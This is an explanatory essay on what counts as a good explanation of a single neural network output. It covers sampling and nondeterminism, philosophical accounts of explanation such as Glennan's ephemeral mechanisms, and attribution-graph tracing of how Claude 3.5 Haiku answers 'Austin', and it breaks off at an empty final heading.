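# What counts as a good explanation of a single neural network output

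## What it means to explain one output

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps use stored numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs suit the task. Networks write text, score loan applications and sort medical images. When an output matters to people, they tend to ask why the network produced it, such as why a chatbot named the wrong city or why software classed a woman's mammogram as "dense tissue". Research on such questions is broadly called explainable AI. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for answers in the network's own parts and calculations.

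### From scores to a token

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, write in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. To choose each new token, the model runs one full calculation, called a forward pass, which takes the text so far and produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, explains the arithmetic. The last layer of the network produces a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. For each candidate token, the model multiplies this list, entry by entry, with a stored list for that token and adds the products to get the token's score. Scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each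 result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens are in the running.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Random draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0 to 0.66 |
| cold | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| late | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |

The software then samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.72, the model writes "cold", although "hot" was almost three times as probable. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a single unlikely draw can change everything that follows.

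The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give "hot" a probability of 0.86. At zero, the software skips the random draw and always picks the highest-scoring token.

The word "cold" resulted from its probability of 0.24 and a draw of 0.72. The forward pass explains the probability, but nothing in the network explains the draw. When a draw like this decides the output, claims about what would have happened otherwise (counterfactuals) need some care.

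### Parts, and how to test claims about them

A mechanism consists of parts whose organised interactions produce the thing to be explained. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a clock, which no longer keeps time if you swap two of its parts, with a pile of sand, which weighs the same if you swap two grains.

The obvious candidates for a network's parts are its individual units, or neurons. Early researchers found units that responded to recognisable visual concepts. But a concept may also be spread over many units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces how that possibility led researchers to look for other kinds of part. One is the feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something people can name, such as "Texas" or "this is a question". Another is the circuit, a subset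 of the network's components and connections said to carry out part of its computation. Some recent circuits have features as their components.

Saying that a circuit does something is a causal claim, so supporting it requires an intervention, which means changing something inside the network or in its input and observing how the output changes. Suppose a researcher trains a small program to tell from a model's internal activity whether a text is about France. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses this distinction. To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to alter that activity and observe the output.

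Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps. For example, someone who counts on their fingers and someone who has memorised the tables will give the same answers to easy sums. A description of finger-counting would be behaviourally faithful to both people but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

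### One occasion or many

To explain one output is to answer a question about a single occasion, such as "Why did the model say 95 here?" "How does the model add?" is a more general question, and a good answer to it covers a whole family of sums, including sums nobody has tried yet. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) compares asking about a single output to asking for a program's execution trace, the record of what it did on one run. Much of the field still separates the two kinds of question. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker et al., 2025), for example, treats them as two directions of research, with explanations of particular predictions under "local explainability" and studies of inner workings under mechanistic interpretability. These directions can overlap, because a researcher can also ask about the inner workings behind one prediction.

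Some definitions, though, make it hard to explain a single output. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a range of examples, and it must be "predictive on new examples" and testable by intervention. Even a true account of one output would fail this definition if it implied nothing about any other output. The encyclopedia entry is more permissive. It counts accounts of how something works and of how something came about as mechanistic, and a single event can have a history of causes.

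Even when the occasion is fixed, "Why 95?" is ambiguous because it nearly always implies an unstated "rather than." Asking why the model wrote 95 rather than 85 may be a question about carrying a ten. Asking why it wrote 95 rather than "ninety-five" is a question about format, which an explanation of carrying would not answer. Asking why it wrote 95 rather than refusing to do the user's homework is a question about how the model handled the request, and the digits hardly matter. One forward pass may account for all of these facts, but different parts of it make the difference to each. The target of explanation is the exact fact to be explained, including its contrast. Two people who disagree about why a model gave some answer may simply have different targets in mind.

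### What "unrepeatable" can mean

People often say that a model's output was a one-off. This can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that the output was sampled, so asking again may produce a different answer. That is true in ordinary use, but Hydari and Iqbal warn against equating "stochastic" with "unrepeatable". The random numbers used in sampling come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Given the same seed, model, text and computing conditions, the model produces the same tokens. Their tutorial includes a script that shows this with two separate copies of GPT-2, a small older model.

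Or they may mean that the context will never recur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens, so the same long conversation won't occur naturally twice. Anyone who saved the text can feed it in again, but nobody can collect a hundred natural occurrences of that conversation and look for what they share, which is how one would normally study a type.

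Finally, the model or its surroundings may have changed. The provider may have updated the weights, or a web page that the model read may have different content now, and reusing the same seed won't restore the old page. Other customers' requests can also affect the output. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with no random draw, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

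The cause was the way servers batch requests. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to reverse their ranking. The team then used routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of SGLang, a system for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent.

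The forward pass is deterministic, so anyone who has kept the weights, the input and the computing conditions can run it again and get exactly the same numbers. Whether someone can repeat a particular output in practice depends mostly on what they kept, and a customer of a commercial service has usually kept only the text.

### All the arithmetic, and still a question

Anyone who can rerun a forward pass can get a complete and exact account of how the output arose by listing every multiplication in order. Historians and doctors never have such a complete record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will. Yet people who have all this still ask why the model gave its answer. Lillicrap and Kording made the same observation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), when networks were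 much smaller. They could inspect any part of a trained network, but nobody they knew felt that they understood how it worked.

The computation behind a single output is too large for a person to read through. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) put the number of connections in such models at hundreds of billions. If a model has 200 billion connections and uses each one once per token, a person reading one multiplication a second would need more than 6,000 years to read the computation for one token. An answer of several hundred tokens requires several hundred such computations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things researchers still find hard to summarise.

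Reading the full trace faster would not help much, because the trace does not show which of its lines are relevant to a given question. It is the same whether the question is "why 95 rather than 85?" or "why 95 rather than a refusal?" The trace may also be at the wrong level. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) argues that explanations discard and merge detail from many parts of a network, so individual weights may not even be needed. There is also no single right level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on biology to argue that mechanisms exist at several levels at once and that the purpose of the inquiry determines which level matters.

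Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), come close to saying that the arithmetic is no explanation at all. They call a complete mathematical description, on its own, useless for explaining what a model does in a specific context. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), take the opposite view. They think the arithmetic explains the output perfectly well, and that people lack something other than an explanation.

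Their argument starts from four accounts of explanation that philosophers developed for science in general. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the oldest in the 1940s, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Hempel's later version uses statistical laws instead of strict ones, so the event follows only with high probability. In Wesley Salmon's account, an explanation identifies the causal processes and interactions that led to the event. In the "new mechanist" account, it identifies the entities and activities that regularly bring the event about.

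Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts to a network that sorts mammograms by tissue density. To explain one classification deductively, they list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. Together, these imply the classification. For the two causal accounts, they describe signals passing from node to node through the layers. The statistical account fits less well because they use it to explain how often the network is right rather than any single output.

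The indefeasibility thesis holds that adding complexity to an explanation does not stop it from being one. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from the fifty narrower laws that together imply that law, and the longer argument is still a deduction. Likewise, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. But complexity can prevent understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. An engineer may follow an account that a radiologist cannot. On this view, interpretation means turning one explanation into another that somebody can understand, for instance by replacing an unnamed variable with "radiologically white tissue", or by narrowing a general account to one patient's scan.

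If they are right, the puzzle is mostly about what the word "explanation" means. The full arithmetic would count as an explanation, and people who ask for something more would be asking for an interpretation.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, disputes this by pointing to a fifth account of explanation, which the original argument left out. For the philosopher Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from few principles, "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". A list of weights, by contrast, brings in an enormous number of premises and covers only breast images. On this account, complexity does count against an explanation, and the mammogram network has none. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, replied that Kitcher's test grades whole theories, so a single derivation that belongs to a poor theory is still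 an explanation, though an unimpressive one. Their reply saves the thesis but allows that reuse may be what separates impressive explanations from the rest. A person who asks why a model gave some answer presumably wants a good explanation.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true account of the source. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights, since many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This seems weak, because anyone who has the model file can read the weights that training produced, even if it could have produced others. His other reason is harder to dismiss. Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights states particular facts about one artefact. But the network applies the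 same weights to every input it could receive, which is a kind of generality, and whether it is the right kind is close to the central question.

On Kitcher's account, the recurrence that matters is the same parts doing the same job for different inputs. Rerunning a saved forward pass doesn't show this, because the second run only repeats the first. An explanation built on recurring parts can be checked on other inputs, and it is shorter than the full arithmetic of the forward pass. But someone who asks about one output has not asked about other cases. The true answer may be a set of causes that came together only once, and philosophers disagree about whether that can count as a mechanism. This leaves open whether a good explanation of a single output must rest on something that recurs, or whether a faithful account of what happened on one occasion is enough.

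## Roland Barthes and the laundry truck: can a one-off event have a mechanism?

In *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation* (2009), the philosopher Stuart Glennan argues that causes which came together only once can still form a mechanism, which he calls "ephemeral". His main example is the death of the French literary critic Roland Barthes. In 1980 Barthes had lunch in Paris with François Mitterrand, and as he crossed a street on his way home, a laundry truck hit and fatally injured him.

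Glennan writes about historical explanation, by which he means explaining a particular event by telling how it came about. Historians do this, and so do geologists explaining how one valley formed or astronomers explaining the origin of the solar system. Glennan contrasts it with explaining things that happen repeatedly, such as how cells divide or how stars generate energy. "Why did the model output 95 here?" is a historical question in this sense.

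### Laws, processes and systems

The oldest account that Glennan responds to is Carl Hempel's. In 1942 Hempel argued that historians, like physicists, must deduce an event from laws to explain it. Explaining Barthes's death this way would require a law about what happens to people hit by vehicles of a certain weight and speed. Every earlier link in the story would need a law too, including laws about who accepts lunch invitations and when people step off the kerb. Hempel later allowed statistical laws, but the premises still had to give good reason to expect the event.

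Critics doubted that such laws exist. They also found deductions from true premises that explain nothing. Suppose someone casts a spell on some salt and drops it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so it follows that this salt will too, but the spell has nothing to do with it. Other cases suggest that an explanation need not make the event likely. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, yet most people with syphilis never get it. Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that the syphilis still explains the paresis.

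Salmon based explanation on causes instead of laws. He saw the world as a network of processes, which he called the causal nexus. A causal process keeps its structure as it moves through time and can carry a change along with it, as a rolling ball carries a scratch. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other. Barthes walking and the truck driving were two such processes, and they interacted when the truck hit him. The network behind any event stretches back indefinitely, so practical interests determine how much of it goes into an explanation.

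Salmon's account seems to suit single events well, since it requires no law about critics and trucks. Christopher Hitchcock used a game of pool to show what it leaves out. A player chalks the cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue sets the cue ball moving and leaves a blue mark on it. Both changes happen at the same place and time, and the cue ball carries both to the eight ball, but only the motion explains why the eight ball goes in. Salmon's account identifies the right events but not which of their properties matter. Hempel's account has the same problem of relevance, as the example of the spell on the salt showed.

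Another problem is grain, or how finely to describe the causes. Suppose the KGB catches a spy because a mole in the CIA telephoned with information. We could describe the call as a series of electrical signals, but the KGB would still have caught the spy if the mole had written a letter or handed over a flash drive. Salmon later made this problem worse by defining causal interactions as exchanges of physically conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum. The call may well have involved an exchange of energy, but the KGB caught the spy because of the information it conveyed.

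Glennan finds both problems in historical narratives. Like Salmon's network, a historical narrative has many branches that converge on the final event. Defenders of narrative say that historians can see one event producing the next without relying on a generalisation, but that doesn't explain how historians distinguish relevant factors, like the motion in the earlier example, from irrelevant ones, like the chalk. Narratives also change grain abruptly. An account of the Confederate defeat at Gettysburg may go from one commander's state of mind to the movements of whole army corps, and a theory of narrative ought to explain why such shifts are legitimate.

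The new mechanists, whose account of explanation Erasmus and colleagues applied to mammograms, can deal with both problems. They usually describe mechanisms as stable systems whose parts interact, such as a washing machine, an eye or the geyser Old Faithful. They describe the interactions with "change-relating" generalisations, which specify how changing a property of one part changes a property of another. For example, changing the cue ball's speed, but not its colour, changes where the eight ball ends up. The right grain is the one at which such generalisations hold. But this approach explains a single event by showing that a type of mechanism that operates on many occasions also operated on this one, and no stable system of that kind produced Barthes's death.

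### Glennan's three conditions

Glennan therefore keeps part of the new mechanists' definition and loosens the rest. An ephemeral mechanism is a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

1. Direct, invariant, change-relating generalisations describe how the parts interact.
2. Chance or outside factors may have brought the parts together.
3. The arrangement of the parts is short-lived and unstable, and it does not belong to a type that occurs many times.

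In Barthes's case the parts include Barthes, the other guests at the lunch, the stoplights and pavements on his route, and the truck. With slightly different timing he would have lived. Glennan does not insist that the meeting was accidental. If rival critics had hired both the truck driver and the waiters, the arrangement would have been deliberate but still a single occurrence, unlike deaths by guillotine, which happened regularly in France.

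Once the parts have met, they interact in a regular way. Heavy, solid, fast-moving objects injure the people they hit. This generalisation shows which properties of the truck were relevant. Its speed was, because a slower truck would have done less damage, but the name painted on its side made no difference. The generalisation also shows the level of detail at which to describe the truck. The truck moved as one object, and its whole mass made the impact deadly. A bumper alone would have had too little momentum, so an explanation that mentioned only the bumper would pick out the wrong part.

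Such generalisations can fail, unlike Hempel's laws. A regiment usually marches when its general orders it to, but a garbled message or a mutiny can stop it. In *Singular and General Causal Relations* (2011), Glennan argues that the generalisations describe interactions rather than govern them, so they are not laws under another name. Caffeine reliably makes him more active, but his own metabolism produces the effect each time, at a particular place and time, and the generalisation is true because of those particular occasions.

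Glennan draws support from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that an effect is something that comes out of a cause, however unusual the case. In Greek myth, Athena sprang from Zeus's head after Hephaestus split it open with an axe. The story is false, but not because axe blows to the head don't generally produce children. Glennan admits that his argument doesn't extend to fundamental physics, where interactions have no smaller mechanism behind them. There, the view that laws govern every interaction fits the evidence as well as his own does.

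### Likelihood and grain

Glennan's account excludes some stories that people would ordinarily accept as explanations. He imagines a graduate student whose mother dies, whose girlfriend leaves him and who fails his exams, all in a short time, and who then takes his own life. Even if these events prompted the suicide, no reliable generalisation links such circumstances to such an act, so Glennan concludes that the story does not explain the death. He writes that a narrative fails to explain to the extent that it fails to show that the outcome was necessary, though elsewhere in the paper he asks only that the outcome be likely.

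This is a large concession, because it brings back Hempel's demand that an explanation give reason to expect the event. It also conflicts with Salmon's verdict that syphilis explains paresis even though it seldom leads to it. It may matter that paresis has only one cause, so a doctor who observes it can be confident about where it came from, whereas suicides have many different histories. But a lottery win is also improbable, and "her number came up" still seems to be a true statement about why a person is suddenly rich. If Glennan's requirement is right, it creates difficulties for any output that depends on a random draw, such as "cold", which the forward pass gave a probability of only 0.24.

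Whether a mechanism counts as ephemeral depends partly on how one describes what it produced. Historians often say that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused World War I, and also that the war was practically inevitable, given Europe's alliances, its arms race and its systems for mobilising reserves. Glennan sees no contradiction, because the two claims describe the event at different levels of detail. A chance arrangement produced the particular war that began on a particular date, while a stable system produced the event described more coarsely, as a war between the great powers. These look like two different things to explain, with different contrasts: why the war began in the summer of 1914 rather than a few years later, and why Europe had a great war rather than lasting peace.

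The stock market crash of 2008 can also be explained in both ways. One explanation follows particular decisions, such as not bailing out the bank Lehman Brothers. Another treats the crash as the end of a speculative bubble, like the one in shares of the French Mississippi Company in the 1720s.

People who describe the same outcome at the same grain can still disagree about how much could have gone differently without changing it, which is a question of fact. For example, some historians think the Allies were almost certain to win World War II once the United States had joined, because American factories were out of the enemy's reach. Others think victory in the Pacific depended on luck at the Battle of Midway, where a couple of pilots landed the crucial bombs.

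### How regular must a mechanism be?

Glennan's proposal departed from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's 2000 definition, which requires mechanisms to work in the same way always or for the most part. Jim Bogen had already attacked that requirement in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005). He argued that a cause can produce an effect without producing it regularly. A nerve cell's release of its chemical messengers is a standard example of a mechanism, yet it fails more often than it succeeds. Bogen called the belief that some hidden regularity accounts for every failure "an article of faith".

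Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, give several arguments for Bogen's view. They imagine a universe that contains only two billiard balls, which collide once. Whether the balls affected each other does not seem to depend on what other balls do, since there are none. In a more realistic case, two nerve cells, A and B, both connect to a third, C. If A fires alone, C fires half the time, and the same is true of B. C never fires by itself. If all three fire, A may have caused C to fire, or B may have, or both, and the known regularities are the same in each case. They therefore don't settle which of these explains why C fired on this occasion.

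Craver and Kaiser conclude that what matters is how a mechanism works when it works, "however infrequently". A chain of causes that occurs only once is then the extreme case. Bogen and those who follow him could accept the actual chain of events that led to Barthes's death as its explanation, even if nothing like it ever happens again. They could also drop Glennan's requirement that the interactions be regular. Craver and Kaiser don't commit themselves to dropping it, and they note that people might never discover a one-off mechanism that had no regular interactions. This seems to favour Glennan in practice, because a person who wants to know which causes mattered needs some way to tell.

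Holly Andersen's *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (2011) defends a broad requirement that mechanisms be regular. It classifies the kinds of regularity a mechanism can have and where in the mechanism they lie. Krickel reports that, on this view, a mechanism that usually fails can still be regular if we can identify what interfered each time it failed, or if it succeeds at a steady rate.

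In *A field guide to mechanisms*, Andersen replies to Glennan that if any causal chain counts as a mechanism, the concept loses much of what made it useful for describing science. Mechanisms have explanatory power mainly because they recur, so one account covers many cases. Scientists find them through repeated experiments, which are impossible for an event that happens only once. Andersen can still explain a single event by treating it as an instance of a type. She would presumably explain Barthes's injuries as an instance of what happens when heavy vehicles hit pedestrians. The events that led him into the road would form a causal chain, but not a mechanism in her sense.

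In *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, Lane DesAutels argues that if mechanisms must be fully regular, too few processes qualify for the concept to be useful. But without any regularity, mechanisms cannot support predictions or guide interventions. DesAutels therefore proposes a middle position, a stochastic definition on which a mechanism may produce its result only with some probability. An unlikely event could then presumably have a mechanistic explanation, as long as the process behind it had a real tendency to produce such events. The collision would qualify more easily than the whole journey from the lunch table to the truck.

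Krickel asks what makes a general explanation true, and leaves open whether one-off chains are mechanisms. On her account, a type of mechanism explains a type of event if it produces that type of event more often than it produces any other, or if it produces that type of event more often than any other mechanism does. Damage to DNA explains cancer by the second condition, even though most damaged cells never become cancerous. Laundry trucks meet neither condition as an explanation of critics' deaths, since they seldom kill critics and critics mostly die of other things. This doesn't count against the claim that one truck killed one critic. Krickel assumes that general explanations are true because of what happens in particular cases, so a separate account is needed for the single case.

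Glennan's use of the word "mechanism" has gained support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept, and it leaves out regularity to allow for mechanisms that work only once. But Andersen's point about experiments does not depend on how the word is defined. Glennan knows from other collisions between trucks and people that the truck's momentum mattered. If an event has no similar cases, he has little evidence about which factors mattered.

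### The conditions applied to a network

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the new mechanists' ideas to neural networks. In a network that classifies images, the parts include units, filters and layers. The process starts with an image and ends with a probability for each class. Under stable conditions, Rabiza writes, this process has the "deterministic regularity" of a genuine mechanism. This treats the network as a stable system, like the washing machine. Asking whether a single forward pass could be an ephemeral mechanism extends Glennan's conditions to a case he did not discuss.

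The interactions between a network's parts are certainly regular. Suppose that unit B receives signals from units A and C through weights of 0.5 and −3 and, like many units, outputs zero whenever the total is negative. Its output is then:

B = max(0, 0.5 × A − 3 × C)

Raising A by 1 always adds 0.5 to the total, whatever the input to the network. Few generalisations about trucks are so dependable.

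Yet the same weights can produce different arrangements on different inputs. If an input makes A equal 2 and C equal 1, the total is −2 and B outputs 0. Raising A to 3 leaves B's output at 0, because the total is still negative. If another input makes A equal 2 and C equal 0, B outputs 1, and raising A to 3 increases that to 1.5. So A affects B on the second input but not on the first. The input comes from outside the network and determines which connections matter, much as the timing of Barthes's walk determined which vehicles in Paris mattered.

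A forward pass is deterministic, so it also meets the demand that the graduate student's story did not. But the complete arithmetic does not show which steps were relevant or how finely to describe them. Glennan finds the same two problems in Salmon's network of causes.

It is harder to say whether the arrangement is a one-off. It lasts for a single forward pass, and the next input produces another. But an exact rerun brings back the same arrangement, whereas Barthes's walk home from lunch could not be repeated. Glennan's definition of an ephemeral mechanism excludes arrangements of a "multiply-realized" type, but when he discusses Barthes he writes "multiply realizable". A forward pass is ephemeral until an engineer reruns it if the excluded type must actually have occurred many times, but no saved forward pass is ephemeral if the type only has to be repeatable.

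Andersen faces a similar choice. Her field guide counts things that "do or straightforwardly could recur", while the earlier paper, as Krickel quotes it, counts only actual occurrences.

Read literally, then, Glennan's last condition fails for a forward pass that somebody has saved and rerun. But we learn little from an exact rerun about whether the mechanism is stable, because nothing varies between the runs. A guillotine is a stable mechanism because it worked on different people, on different days and in different weather. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of evolution and playing it again, and argued that small chance differences would have led to very different animals. A replay without any differences could not have shown how much had depended on luck.

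A better test is whether the same parts do the same job for different inputs, which is the kind of recurrence that matters on Kitcher's account. If they do so across many prompts, the arrangement resembles the guillotine, but if a slight rewording brings different parts into play, it resembles the laundry truck. Many cases will fall in between, and the answer depends on the level of detail, as it did for World War I. If we describe an arrangement by its exact numbers, almost every new input produces a new one, but thousands of sums may share an arrangement described as "add the ones digits and carry". Once we have chosen a level of detail, we need experiments to find out whether the arrangement recurs, and some have found that circuits differ between prompts for the same task.

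Whether a rerun reproduces the event also depends on what we are trying to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit mechanistic interpretability to explaining why the model outputs the probabilities it does, and they separate the model from the larger system that uses those probabilities to write text. On their definition, the thing to explain is the 0.24 probability of "cold", rather than the word itself, and every exact rerun reproduces that probability.

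Exact reruns answer Andersen's objection that nobody can experiment on a one-off mechanism. Glennan has to rely on what is known about other trucks to show that the name on the truck was irrelevant, but a researcher with a saved forward pass can restore the whole arrangement, change one part and see whether the output changes. The arrangement may never occur with another input, and the result may not hold for other prompts, but the experiment still gives direct evidence about that output.

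## "The capital of the state containing Dallas is": tracing one answer through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the correct answer, "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same within its forward pass, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce the same word, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which had happened.

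### Building the graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from "Dallas" to the final "is". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each token separately. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read.

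The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features in place of neurons. It had 30 million features and was trained to keep only a few active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports an average of 235 active features per token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it. If those texts are mostly about Texas, they label it "Texas".

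The transcoder for Haiku imitated the model's MLP layers imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a smaller research model with a transcoder, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts.

Explaining one output requires a closer match to the original model, so the researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's result differs from the original's, they add the difference back as a fixed amount, shown in the diagram as an "error node". They also take the attention patterns from the original model's run, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed.

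The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The matching output is weak evidence that the two models work the same way, because the error nodes correct any difference between them, whatever its source. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the corrections guarantee behavioural faithfulness on one prompt but not explanatory faithfulness.

Holding attention fixed makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

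effect of A on B = activity of A × weight from A to B

A feature becomes active if the effects reaching it add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a feature for capitals contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the total is 3.5, and the Texas feature accounts for 57 percent of it. Researchers can therefore rank the causes by size, which helps with the problem of relevance that Salmon's account left open.

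The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely outputs, and arrows for the effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output along all paths. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group features by hand that have related meanings and similar roles. One feature in the Dallas graph's "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The researchers count it simply as "Texas" because the legal part of its meaning hardly matters for this prompt.

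### Two steps and a shortcut

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, and all three groups raise the score of "Austin". The answer depends on an intermediate step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

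The graph also has arrows directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut at the same time as the two-step route. The shortcut is one of the causes of this particular output, though someone who wanted to know how the model answers such questions in general might treat it as a detail.

The researchers traced the graph backwards from the score of "Austin", so it explains why that score was high. It does not directly explain why "Austin" beat a particular rival, such as "Houston". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version of the method for models with up to 14 billion weights. This version can trace the difference between two scores, which cancels out anything that favours both cities equally. It also needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools required a set of examples. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features,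 hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Which tests could have failed?

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for Haiku itself are hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues tested them by intervening in Haiku after they had settled on the features' labels and groups. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values.

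Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model produced other states' capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers also replaced Texas with another state inside the model. They first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features in the middle and "say Sacramento" features near the end. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

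Some of these results were almost bound to come out as predicted. With attention fixed, the weight from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature is fixed too, so lowering the "Dallas" feature lowers the "Texas" feature. Ameisen and colleagues write that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects. Their technique also holds the MLP layers' outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so features up to that layer can respond only as the graph's direct arrows predict. After that layer, the model runs normally.

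Inhibiting a feature tests the later links in a proposed chain more than the first. Suppose feature A is thought to activate B, B to activate C, and C to promote a word. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, but C and the word may not change if the original model has no link from B to C or if something else compensates. The fall in "say Austin" after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" is therefore better evidence than the fall in "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. The Sacramento result seems the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed only the state and the model itself supplied the matching capital.

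These were strong interventions. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers used negative multiples of their original values, and they often activated new features well above their usual levels. They also tended to try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The experiments show that the state features can redirect the answer, but they are a poor guide to how much those features contributed on the original run.

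Whether an intervention of this strength changes the answer depends on which features it targets, at least in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) took prompts about the 49 other states and tried to redirect each answer to Austin, without holding attention fixed. They succeeded for 40 states using feature groups made by their software, and for 38 using human-made groups for Texas. Random sets of the same number of features, from the same layers, never succeeded. Choosing features by influence alone, regardless of meaning, worked for at most 6 states.

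Strength alone therefore doesn't explain the swaps. But Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations worked, including one that changed only the features for the answer. Amplifying "say Austin" would favour "Austin" whether or not the model normally identifies Texas first, so their result is better evidence for the labels than for the two-step path. The labels also worked less well on some other subjects. The success rate was 72.8 percent across all pairs of states, but 18.9 percent on questions about the first names of painters.

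### How faithful is the path?

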